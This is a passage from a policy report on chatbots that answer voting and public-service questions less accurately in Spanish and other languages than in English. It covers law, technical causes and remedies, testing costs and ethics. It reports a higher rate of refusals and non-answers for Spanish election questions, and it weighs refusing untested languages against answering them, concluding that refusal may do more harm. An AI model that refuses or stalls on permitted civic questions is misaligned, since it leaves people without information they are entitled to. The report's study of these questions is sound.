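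Many state consumer laws let individuals sue, but a misled voter may still have no case. For example, a private person can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if she lost money or property, and someone who loses her vote after using a free chatbot has lost neither.

### Private firms that already have language duties

Governments do sometimes tell private businesses which languages to use.

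| Law | Firms it binds | Duty | Why it misses most chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code section 1632 | Businesses that negotiate certain contracts mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean | Give the customer a translated contract before she signs | Covers loans, leases and similar contracts |
| Quebec's Charter of the French Language | Businesses that serve consumers in Quebec | Serve them in French, and offer French software that is technically at least equivalent | Protects only French |
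| Canada's 2023 law on French in federally regulated businesses | Banks, airlines, telephone companies and others under federal regulation | Serve consumers in French in Quebec, and later in some other regions | AI providers are not a federally regulated industry |
| Welsh language standards | Water companies, with power to add firms in sectors such as gas, electricity and telecommunications | Treat Welsh no less favorably in the listed services | The Welsh law does not list AI services |

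The California law has the most useful trigger. A business owes a translation into a language only if it chose to negotiate in that language, so a landlord who rents in Vietnamese can't produce an English-only lease at the end. If he fails to translate it, the tenant can cancel. The FTC's rule on door-to-door sales similarly requires the contract to be in the language of the sales pitch. A provider whose chatbot answers in Spanish has likewise started doing business in Spanish, and a legislature could attach a duty to that choice. But a landlord can avoid the California rule by negotiating in English, and a provider could avoid a similar rule by switching off the languages its chatbot handles badly.

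The software rule in Quebec's Charter of the French Language comes closer to requiring equal accuracy than anything in American law. A company may sell a program in English if customers can also get a French version on terms no less favorable and with technical characteristics at least as good. For a word processor, an inspector can check whether the French version has the same menus. But a chatbot uses one model for every language, and no court seems to have decided whether giving complete answers less often in French makes it technically inferior. Fines for a company's first offense run from C$3,000 to C$30,000, and each day of a violation can count as a separate offense. The rule covers only French, Quebec's majority language, so it doesn't help the province's Spanish or Arabic speakers get equal service in their own languages.

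The justification for the Welsh language standards for water companies is that households can't choose another supplier, so a Welsh speaker has no other way to get better service. This doesn't apply well to chatbots because users can switch, although they can only choose sensibly if they know how accurate each chatbot is in their language. Competition is therefore a stronger argument against an accuracy floor than against publishing results.

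California also has a general ban on discrimination by businesses, the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which lists "primary language" among the protected characteristics. But the act does not require services or documents in languages other than English beyond what other laws require. Plaintiffs usually also have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. The act would probably stop a company from refusing Spanish-speaking customers, but it wouldn't require good answers in Spanish.

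### The Digital Services Act and elections

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot designated under the act. ChatGPT had reported 159 million users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been designated since 2023, so the act already covered the AI answers inside them.

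Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a designated company must look for "systemic risks" from its service at least once a year, including any foreseeable negative effect on elections. It must also consider effects on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which prohibits discrimination based on language. The assessment must take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects", according to the copy of Article 34 in Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025). Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

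The commission gave more detail in its election guidelines, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). Several of its recommendations bear on chatbots:

- base AI answers about elections on official sources as far as possible
- warn users about errors and point them to authoritative sources
- set measures of factual accuracy for answers about elections, and keep monitoring them
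- design safeguards for the linguistic context in which they will operate

Together, the last two recommendations come close to calling for companies to measure accuracy in each language, though no single paragraph does so. For example, a Hungarian speaker in Romania might ask ChatGPT in Hungarian how to vote in a Romanian election. If OpenAI tested such questions only in Romanian, it would be hard to argue that it had considered the linguistic side of the risk.

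The company could still do less, because the guidelines are recommendations and apply to AI only as far as is technically feasible. The act requires "reasonable" measures and sets no required score, so its standard is closer to meaningful access than to equal accuracy. It also applies more readily to elections than to public services, because a wrong deadline for a housing benefit would count only if someone could argue that it was a risk to fundamental rights or consumer protection.

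It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159 million people are users of ChatGPT's search function, and that the chatbot often replies without searching. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the commission has not settled this. This matters because the answers least clearly covered by the law may be the worst ones. In the June 2026 tests, answers without citations, a likely sign that the model hadn't searched, failed most often.

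Experience with older platforms gives little reason to expect quick results. *From First to Second Iteration*, an analysis by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on elections between companies' first and second risk reports. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a July 2026 critique, calls the regulators' own first overview largely a descriptive compilation. The first companies designated, in April 2023, published their risk reports 19 months later, in November 2024. At that pace, the public would first read OpenAI's report in about March 2028.

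The act may be most useful for the access it gives outsiders. Independent auditors must check each designated company every year, and approved researchers can demand internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A group that wanted to repeat the English–Spanish comparison in Hungarian, Russian or Catalan would have a legal basis for requesting data, which no American researcher has. The commission can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

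### What the new AI laws cover

No American law or bill on AI from 2025 or 2026 appears to set an accuracy standard for any language. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law focuses on catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Incomplete Spanish answers about mail ballots would fall far below that threshold, even in large numbers.

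The California law mentions languages once. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a short report that includes the languages the model supports, but the developer doesn't have to disclose how well the model works in each one. An amendment could require a test score beside each language, which would give a consumer protection agency an official claim to check. Developers could respond by listing fewer languages, as they could with an accuracy floor.

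New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar one. Both address the same kind of severe risk as California's. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. This will at least create a group of auditors with access to the companies, but they will check safety commitments, not answers about voting.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer, because it defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavor people with limited English proficiency. But the act covered systems that make or help make important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan or a government service. It exempted chatbots that only answer questions, as long as their terms of use banned discriminatory content. The act would have covered software that wrongly rejected a Spanish speaker's application for benefits, but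 not a chatbot that told her the wrong deadline. It never took full effect, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a narrower law based on notices, corrections and human review.

A legislature that wants to impose a language duty on providers would therefore have to pass a new law. It could require them to publish accuracy scores by language, draw on official information, or reach a minimum score. A more demanding law would probably be harder to defend in an American court.

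### The First Amendment

A law about what chatbots tell voters regulates speech if a chatbot's output is speech, which courts have not settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida refused to hold that it was. A legislature should probably assume that courts will give chatbot output at least some protection, because the people who train a model shape what it produces and its users have their own right to receive information.

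Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". They were objecting to the FTC's proposal, but the same objection could be raised against an accuracy floor, because an official would decide which answers were right and punish a company for the others. Precedent partly supports the objection. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In 1991, partly out of concern for free speech, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on its mushroom guide.

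The best reply is that voting rules are an unusual kind of fact because the government makes them, so whether a spouse may witness a Minnesota ballot isn't a matter of opinion. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The word "intended" is a problem, because a provider whose model repeats an old witness rule isn't trying to mislead anyone. Officials can also be wrong about their own rules, or a court can change them a week before the election, so a statute would need to excuse a provider that relied on the official text at the time.

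A duty to publish scores carries the least legal risk. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can often make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The share of complete answers in Spanish is factual, although companies would certainly argue about the grading. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the requirement forced them to express views on contested subjects. Scores on ballot deadlines seem much less like opinion than those definitions.

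It is harder to predict how a court would treat a duty of equal accuracy. The duty seems closer to an anti-discrimination rule than to censorship, because it would require a provider to serve Spanish speakers as well as English speakers without telling it what to say. But measuring the gap requires deciding which answers are correct, so a court might well treat the duty like an accuracy floor. These free-speech concerns do not limit a city that buys a chatbot for its own website, because the city is then arranging its own speech.

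### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why a voter can't sue Facebook when a friend posts the wrong election day.

Section 230 protects providers from liability for content that somebody else created, but a chatbot writes its own sentences, so the protection doesn't seem to apply. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, says in the magazine Reason that it is no defense for content that ChatGPT creates. Volokh and Bambauer reach the same conclusion about AI-generated content in *Can AI Libel You?* A lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2025) agreed but noted that no court had settled the question. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from the law's protection, but Congress did not pass it.

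Trial courts have so far ruled mainly on related issues. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that one federal district court let a website keep its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, but found that a platform might lose that protection by using AI to rewrite advertisements. The line is harder to draw when a chatbot retrieves text from other sources. If it quotes Hennepin County's 2022 checklist word for word, the outdated witness rule comes from the county, but if it paraphrases the checklist in Spanish, the model has written the sentence. A plain list of links, like the one Google switched to for election questions in February 2026, is probably protected in full, so Section 230 gives companies some reason to answer less.

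Section 230 played little part in the most telling recent case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google because its chatbots had falsely accused him of serious crimes. Google made three arguments for dismissal, about damages, publication and its state of mind, and did not invoke Section 230. In July 2026 Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit. She decided the motion on ordinary defamation law, although she called the case "a new frontier", as Claims Journal (2026) reports. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that courts more widely are leaving Section 230 as it is and letting claims about AI go forward under the usual rules on defective products, negligence and defamation.

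A misled voter would have a harder time than Starbuck, because defamation protects the person a false statement is about. She would have to sue for negligent misinformation, and courts are reluctant to award money for that outside business dealings. A lost vote is also hard to value in money. Evidence that the provider had been warned could still help her. Starbuck had warned Google repeatedly, and what a company knew can decide whether it is liable. If a voter group reports a wrong answer in Somali to the provider in writing, the provider will find it much harder to claim later that nobody had told it.

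Section 230 should matter less for a statute that requires testing or published scores, because such a duty concerns the company's own conduct and doesn't treat the company as a publisher.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has been slow to act, so a duty to be equally accurate across languages would most likely come from a state, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorized, or a court ruling.

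The FTC (2026) argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules on deception. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that the FTC has no power to override state law. Even if the FTC is right, its argument applies poorly to a language duty, because the FTC objects to states making companies alter truthful answers, and a law on Spanish accuracy would require more truthful ones.

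The Justice Department's argument against Colorado is more of a threat. When it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2026, it claimed that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes violates equal protection because it forces companies to take race, sex and religion into account. Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on this claim. A state could reduce the risk by basing the duty on the language of the question. A provider can test its answers in Somali without knowing anything about who is asking, and a white aid worker who writes in Somali would benefit as much as a Somali immigrant.

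Only Congress could settle the matter, and its position has softened. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower and would bar new state obligations on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law requiring providers to publish accuracy scores by language might count as risk transparency, and one requiring independent testing might count as an audit. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. A language duty would probably survive under that version, though Broadband Breakfast says it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

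Even the narrower bill has exceptions for state procurement, for rules on those who deploy AI, and for laws that apply to all businesses. A state that wanted to act in 2027 without waiting for Congress could therefore start by setting rules for the chatbots its agencies buy and acting against false claims about language support. Neither step would give it much control over how ChatGPT answers a voter at home.

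## What providers can do to close the gap, and what it costs

A provider can improve its Spanish answers without waiting for a law. Some remedies are ordinary engineering, such as making the software search before it answers a voting question. Others need people who know election rules and speak the language, who are harder to find. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all took steps before the November 2026 midterms, but none appears to have published the accuracy of its voting answers by language.

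### Why answers get worse outside English

Models learn from far more text in English than in any other language. This probably explains more of the accuracy gap in Japanese or Somali than in Spanish. On Moskvina and colleagues' comprehension puzzles, GPT-4o roughly matched native speakers in Spanish but did far worse than them in Japanese. The size of the language community made a large difference for languages in non-Latin scripts but little for those in the Latin alphabet. But even a model that reads Spanish well may have been trained on many English statements of Minnesota's witness rule and very few Spanish ones.

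Search is a more likely cause of the gap in Spanish. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about fresh BBC stories. The questions came from six regional BBC services, whose local journalists write their own stories instead of translating English ones. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. Across all six languages, failure to find the right page caused more than 70% of the errors. When the chatbots found the right page, they almost always answered correctly.

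Laboratory studies have found the same bias toward English. In tests for *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026), a search component often favored English documents even over documents in the language of the question. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that when the irrelevant document was in English, models were generally less likely to cite the relevant one if it was in another language than if it was also in English.

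This preference may do less harm on American voting questions than on Indian news. The details of a car crash in Kanpur appear first in Hindi, but Minnesota's legislature writes its election law in English. A Spanish page about that law is usually a translation that somebody has to keep current, so an English page can be the better source for a Spanish answer.

For a question asked in Spanish, an English page is still a worse source than an equally good Spanish one. *MLAIRE* (2026) gave models passages with the same meaning, either in English or in the language of the question. With the English passage, accuracy was lower and the models were more likely to reply in the wrong language.

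Chatbots that answer in Spanish rely heavily on English pages. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a Spanish page. The figure comes from the Dewey Square Group's October test, which covered four Spanish questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Probably some of the Spanish pages don't exist, and in other cases the chatbots cited the English version instead. Section 203 covers the whole state of Texas for Spanish, so the state has to publish its election information in Spanish, and a chatbot that cites only the English page there has missed the Spanish version.

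Literal translation adds confusion, as when a Spanish answer blurs the difference between a polling place and a county election office. De la Fuente and colleagues say such translation often made incomplete answers worse, but they didn't count the cases, so it is hard to say how much of the gap it explains.

The remaining cause is that a chatbot may interpret a question in Spanish as being about another country. The known examples are from 2024, when models answered an Arizona voter's question with advice about Mexico or Venezuela. The 2026 test by de la Fuente and colleagues was unlikely to catch this, because each question named the state and the researchers set the user's location to match. A real voter may just ask "¿Puedo votar por correo?" without mentioning Minnesota or even the United States. If the voter's location isn't available, the chatbot should ask for it, which costs almost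 nothing and fixes most of the problem.

### Searching every time, and in which language

A provider can add a classifier, a small program that recognizes questions about voting or benefits, and have the surrounding software run a search every time it detects one, rather than leaving that decision to the model. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. The loss would probably be smaller for voting rules than for recent news, since most of the rules are older and the model may have learned them in training. The classifier also needs its own tests in each language, because one that recognizes "absentee ballot" but not the Hmong equivalent would widen the accuracy gap between the two languages.

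Searching more often is not enough. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 searched in response to 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Two months later, de la Fuente and colleagues found that the same model gave complete answers 64% of the time in English and 50% in Spanish. The two tests used different questions, but a model that nearly always searches can still leave out a deadline.

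Because the best source is often in English, a provider could handle a Spanish question in four steps:

1. Translate the question into English.
2. Search official pages in both languages, and prefer the most recent official text.
3. Translate the relevant passage into Spanish.
4. Write the answer from the translated passage.

Skipping the third step would save time but risk the loss of accuracy that *MLAIRE* measured. Keeping it adds a machine translation that nobody reviews, so a mistake in the translation will carry over into the answer. Searching only in English would also miss information that exists only in Spanish, such as the number of a Spanish-language hotline.

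None of this helps if the official page is out of date. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for outdated pages and PDFs on their own websites, because chatbots use them too. Hennepin County could remove its 2022 checklist in a few minutes, which would help every chatbot that searches the web.

### Data that officials have checked

A web page is an awkward source for a deadline because the model has to find the right date among several. Structured data avoids this by storing each fact in a labeled field, such as "last day to register online", for each state and election. The nonprofit Democracy Works (2026) supplies such data, including voting locations and ID requirements, for every upcoming election in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, down to school boards. Its staff monitor changes and check the information with state and local officials.

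Dates and addresses are the easiest facts to translate because they stay the same: a November 3 deadline is November 3 in both English and Somali. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Looking up the dates in a checked table would have prevented that error in any language.

The data is weaker on conditions and exceptions, which have to be explained in sentences, and in the user's language. Democracy Works writes its voting guidance in English and Spanish, according to its *Preventing Mis- and Disinformation* (2024). A chatbot would have to translate that guidance itself for users who speak Vietnamese or Hmong. The data leaves out towns with fewer than 5,000 people, as well as housing vouchers, food benefits and every other public service. No comparable national source seems to exist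 for them.

There is some evidence that voters like chatbots built on vetted data. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI voter guide based on Ballotpedia's data rated it accurate and unbiased, but voters who need a guide can't reliably judge its accuracy. The same team plans a better test, which will compare the accuracy of leading models with that of VoteMate, an assistant that uses Democracy Works data.

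Even with good data, a model can still leave things out, and omission is the main way Spanish answers fail. De la Fuente and colleagues noticed that models were more reliable when asked about a requirement directly than when it was part of a broader question. The software could therefore break "Can I vote by mail?" into direct questions about whether the voter has to apply, who may witness the ballot, what number goes on the envelope, and when it must arrive. It would then check that the final answer covers each point before showing it to the voter.

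This remedy seems to fit the problem best, but nobody appears to have tested it on voting questions in two languages. It would make answers longer and slower. Somebody would also have to write a checklist for each topic in each state and update it whenever the law changed.

### Glossaries, warnings and links

A glossary gives the model an approved translation for each election term. The provider can put the relevant entries into the model's instructions so that it translates "polling place" the same way each time. Election offices have already written many of these glossaries, which makes this one of the cheapest remedies on the list. A glossary corrects wrong words, but an answer can use every approved term and still omit the witness requirement. Terms also differ between states, so a single national glossary could give a voter a word that doesn't match the one on her ballot.

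Warnings also cost little, but a general notice that AI can make mistakes gives the reader nothing to act on. It helps least when the reader has limited English proficiency and can't check the answer in English. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that models express uncertainty where a rule is conditional, has changed recently or varies by place. A sentence such as "Minnesota changed its witness rule in 2024, so older guides may be wrong" would be far more useful. But if the new rule isn't in a model's training data, the model needs retrieval to write that warning.

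Links to official help should at least limit the damage from a bad answer, but chatbots often omit them. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that AI connected voters with authoritative information less than half the time. A Spanish speaker also needs the link to lead to a page she can read, and Gardner's 15% suggests that it usually won't. Providers could keep a list of official pages and telephone lines by language and attach the right one automatically. Maintaining the list would be tedious, but it would probably help more people with LEP than a better-worded warning.

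### What the companies did before the midterms

| Provider | Main measures | What it says about languages | Accuracy by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data in ChatGPT, with links to official sources | Live in the US "across languages" | None published |
| Google | Election tools in Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini | Nothing in its announcement | None published |
| Anthropic | Banner linking to TurboVote, and tests of how often Claude searches | Nothing in its announcement | None published |

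OpenAI made the broadest promise. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) states in an October 20 update that the integration brings registration rules, deadlines and voting locations directly into ChatGPT. The update doesn't specify which languages the phrase "across languages" covers, or whether a Vietnamese speaker gets text that a person has checked or a translation by the model.

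Google's measures, announced on September 9, include interactive tools that show polling places and registration deadlines, using data from state and local governments and Democracy Works (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). These tools appear in ordinary search results, so they may reach people who never open a chatbot.

Anthropic's banner sends users to TurboVote, which Democracy Works runs. The link is reliable even when Claude's answer is wrong, but a voter who reads a wrong deadline stated confidently beside the banner has no particular reason to click. If TurboVote's guidance is still only in English and Spanish, the banner does little for a Hmong speaker. Anthropic's search tests recorded whether Claude searched, not whether its answer was right, and the company published search rates by model but not by language.

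The technical reports that accompany new models, often called system cards, don't fill this gap. Providers such as Anthropic mostly publish multilingual scores on translated exams, which are a poor guide to how accurately a model answers questions about voting.

Outside testers have documented part of the problem. De la Fuente and colleagues ran their test in June, before OpenAI's integration existed. Gardner's figures, from the autumn, show a further problem that accuracy scores can hide. When the Dewey Square Group asked the same voting questions in both languages, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. The published summary doesn't separate deliberate refusals from technical failures. A company that had made its chatbot more cautious about elections would need a different fix from one whose software failed on Spanish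 input.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post's test of more than 3,000 voter guides, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships did not prevent significant errors. ChatGPT, for example, listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot. Many errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. Making a voter guide is harder than answering a question about a deadline, and some of the testing may have taken place before OpenAI's October launch, so the errors don't show that the integration failed at its main purpose. No outside group seems to have compared ChatGPT's answers before and after the launch in any language, including English.

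The timing also limited the benefit, because Minnesota held its primary in August, two months before OpenAI's integration went live. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that such partnerships concentrate on major national elections and leave primaries, local elections and off-year elections less protected.

### What it costs to test before release

De la Fuente and colleagues want developers to check whether answers in other languages are as complete as those in English. They argue that the gap is unlikely to close on its own as models improve, because it comes from omission rather than missing knowledge. Their results are mixed on this. GPT-5.5, the best model in English, had the smallest gap, but Gemini 3.5 Flash came second in English and scored more than 20 points lower in Spanish. Providers therefore need to measure the gap rather than assume that a better model will have a smaller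 one.

Suppose a provider tests one model in ten languages, including English. It asks 15 questions for each of the 50 states and runs each question three times:

10 × 50 × 15 × 3 = 22,500 answers

If a person needs ten minutes to grade each answer, grading 22,500 answers would take 3,750 hours and cost $225,000 at $60 an hour. Producing the answers would cost about $400 to $4,000, based on the June 2026 test, where the average answer cost between 1.7 cents (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 17.5 cents (GPT-5.5).

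The test also needs 750 reference answers, one for each question in each state. At two hours apiece, these would add 1,500 hours, or $90,000. But the provider could use the same answers for all ten languages, and other providers could use them too, so it would make sense for a nonprofit or a public body to write them once.

| Method | Answers graded by people | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People grade everything | 22,500 | 3,750 | $225,000 |
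| One run instead of three | 7,500 | 1,250 | $75,000 |
| 300 random questions per language, one run | 3,000 | 500 | $30,000 |
| A model grades everything and people check 10% | 2,250 | 375 | $22,500 |

Cutting three runs to one saves two-thirds of the money, and the provider mainly loses information about how much answers vary between attempts.

Sampling 300 questions gives a decent estimate of the overall score, with a margin of error of about 5 points for a model that gives complete answers 70% of the time. But that leaves an average of only six questions per state in each language. If the Somali answer about Minnesota's ballot deadline is wrong, there is a 60% chance that the sample doesn't include that question. A provider could reduce this risk by always including questions where a mistake could cause someone to lose their vote and questions about rules that changed in the past two years,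 then sampling the rest.

Automated grading saves the most money and has the least visible risk. De la Fuente and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers to their leading questions. Analysts reviewed 5% of these grades and put the model's accuracy between 92% and 100%. People made the final grading decisions on ordinary voter questions, where a missing exception matters.

The danger is a grader that is worse in one language than another. Suppose that 80% of a model's English answers and 65% of its Hmong answers are complete. The automatic grader wrongly passes 5% of the deficient English answers, but 40% of the deficient Hmong ones, because it overlooks omissions in Hmong. The measured scores are then

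English: 80 + (0.05 × 20) = 81%

Hmong: 65 + (0.40 × 35) = 79%

A 15-point gap now looks like 2 points, so the provider would release the model believing that it had nearly reached equal accuracy. The 10% human check should reveal the problem, since it includes 225 Hmong answers, but only if reviewers score the answers without seeing the machine's grades and the provider reports each language's results separately.

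These sums cover one round of tests on one model. A provider that updated its model four times a year would pay $900,000 a year to have people grade every answer each time, or $90,000 with the 10% check. Either amount is small for a company like Google. A county that wants to test a chatbot on its own website can't afford the full test, but it needs to cover only one state's rules. In ten languages, that would be 450 answers, which would take 75 hours and cost $4,500 to grade.

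Fixing the problems that tests reveal can cost more than running the tests. Among the five models with price data in the June test, more expensive models tended to give more complete answers. Average completeness across both languages was 85.7% for GPT-5.5 and 51.3% for DeepSeek. At the prices in that test, moving a million civic questions from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5 would cost $158,000. Five models are too few to show that paying more produces better answers, but a provider could reasonably send voting questions to its strongest model and recipe questions to a cheaper one.

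### Navajo, Yup'ik and other languages with little text

The usual remedies are limited for a language such as Navajo, or Yup'ik in southwestern Alaska, because there is little text to train on and there are few official pages to retrieve. Many of the voters who most need help are older people who speak the language but don't read it. They need a voice service, since they couldn't read even a perfect written answer. A voice service can also fail in new ways, because it depends on speech recognition and speech synthesis.

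Testing in these languages costs little. The Navajo Nation lies in three states, so the same test would need 3 × 15 × 3 = 135 answers. Speech takes longer to check, so we assume that two people listen to each answer and spend 20 minutes each. Checking would then take 90 hours and cost $5,400 at $60 an hour. For Yup'ik, which would be tested in one state, it would take 30 hours and cost $1,800.

Graders have to know the language, the dialect and the election rules. Few people do, and they are often the interpreters election offices need in the weeks before an election. If a technology company hired them in October to grade a chatbot, voters could end up worse off. Automated grading would still require speakers of the language, since only Yup'ik speakers can check whether a model grades Yup'ik well. The provider would have to have the grading done months before the election and pay graders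 enough to make it worth their time.

It might be safer not to generate speech. Speakers could record approved answers to the 15 core questions, and the chatbot or a telephone line would play the right one. The community could hear beforehand exactly what voters will hear. But recordings can't answer follow-up questions, and someone has to remake them when a rule changes. Alaska's experience also suggests that their content matters as much as their existence. In *Toyukak v. Treadwell* (2014), a federal court held that the state had violated Section 203 by giving Yup'ik and Gwich'in speakers much less election information than English speakers received.

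Communities may also have good reasons to refuse a provider's request for recordings or texts. Outsiders have often collected material in Indigenous languages and kept control of it. In 2019, Indigenous data experts published the CARE Principles, under which communities should have authority over data about them and benefit from its use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition from recordings the community gave it, and has declined to hand the data to large technology companies.

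A provider that wanted Navajo recordings for election help could agree to use them only for that purpose, keep them out of general training and delete them on request. Deletion is difficult once a model has learned from the data, which is another reason to play the recordings instead of training a model on them. If a tribe says no, the provider should accept that and refer voters to the tribe's or county's interpreters. A duty of equal accuracy in every language would need an exception for this case, or it would give companies a reason to pressure communities for their data.

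### Three ways to cover many languages

A provider has to decide how its chatbot should respond to voting questions in languages the provider hasn't tested. The most generous policy is to answer in every language the model can write. This is roughly what happens today, and it gives some help to people who have no official translation. But for a chatbot that writes in 100 languages, full human grading would cost $2.25 million per round, if enough graders could be found. In practice, most languages would go untested, and a Karen speaker would have no way of knowing that hers was one of them.

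A threshold list is more manageable. The provider tests and maintains the languages on the list and publishes their scores, so the cost is predictable and users can see how well the provider does in each one. But any cutoff is unfair to the small communities it excludes. A provider that drew up its own list might also choose the languages in which it already does well, so it would be better for someone else to choose them.

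The third option is to decline voting questions in untested languages and refer people to human help. Whether this is safer depends on how many people the referral helps. Suppose 100 Hmong speakers ask about a ballot deadline. If the chatbot answers, 60 get a complete answer, 10 get a harmful one, and 30 are neither helped nor harmed. If it refers them all to a telephone line, 40 call and get a complete answer, and the rest give up. Answering then helps 20 more people but harms 10. It is the better policy only if the damage from a harmful answer is less than twice the benefit of a complete one, which seems unlikely when the harm is a lost vote.

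If the line closes at five and only 10 people get through, answering helps 50 more people and harms the same 10. Refusing would now be justified only if the harm were at least five times the benefit. Nobody seems to have measured, in any language, how many people follow a chatbot's referral, so a provider that refuses can't know that it is doing less harm.

The most sensible arrangement is probably for the chatbot to answer in full only in the listed languages. In other languages, it would give the dates and addresses it can copy from checked data, say that it hasn't been tested on the rest, and offer the phone number of someone who speaks the language. Many Spanish speakers now appear to get a referral in English to an English website, which shouldn't count as help.

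## Arguments for and against a duty of equal accuracy

Philosophers have long argued about what a state owes people who speak a minority language, but have written little about what a chatbot company owes them. Recent work on AI mostly covers related questions. For example, *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) calls for guaranteed equal performance across languages, and a journal issue called *Language, Law and Rights* (2025) deals with AI and the law. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for or against equal accuracy on civic information, so most of the arguments come from older debates.

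### Two reasons to care about language

In *Language and Distributive Justice*, the political philosopher Patten (2015) distinguishes two reasons why justice might require help in a minority language. The first is practical, since people who can't use the dominant language lose opportunities. The second is that people care about their first language for its own sake, much as believers care about their religion, so a state that works only in English takes sides against everyone who is attached to another language.

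The two reasons can lead to different policies. If the problem is that people can't use English, the best long-term remedy may be to teach everybody English. If people are entitled to have their attachment to their own language treated fairly, the state should serve them in that language even if they speak English well. Will Kymlicka argued that a government can't be neutral about language, because it has to work in some language. Patten replies that it can work in several and treat them evenhandedly.

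But evenhanded treatment doesn't guarantee equal results. On Patten's account, how much support a language can claim depends on how many people want to use it and how much the support costs. Supporting a small language costs more per speaker, so its speakers can claim less. If a government spent as much per speaker on a Hmong chatbot as on a Spanish one, the Hmong answers would probably still be worse, and Patten's principle would allow that.

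But this scaling applies to people's attachment to a language, not to their practical needs. A Hmong speaker who asks when her ballot is due needs the date, regardless of how many other people speak Hmong. But a telephone interpreter could give it to her just as well. The practical reason therefore supports a right to good information in Hmong from somebody, not necessarily from ChatGPT.

### An equal chance to vote

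The democratic argument for a duty has three premises:

1. A democracy owes every citizen an equal chance to vote.
2. Citizens who get worse instructions have a worse chance.
3. Some citizens now get their instructions from chatbots.

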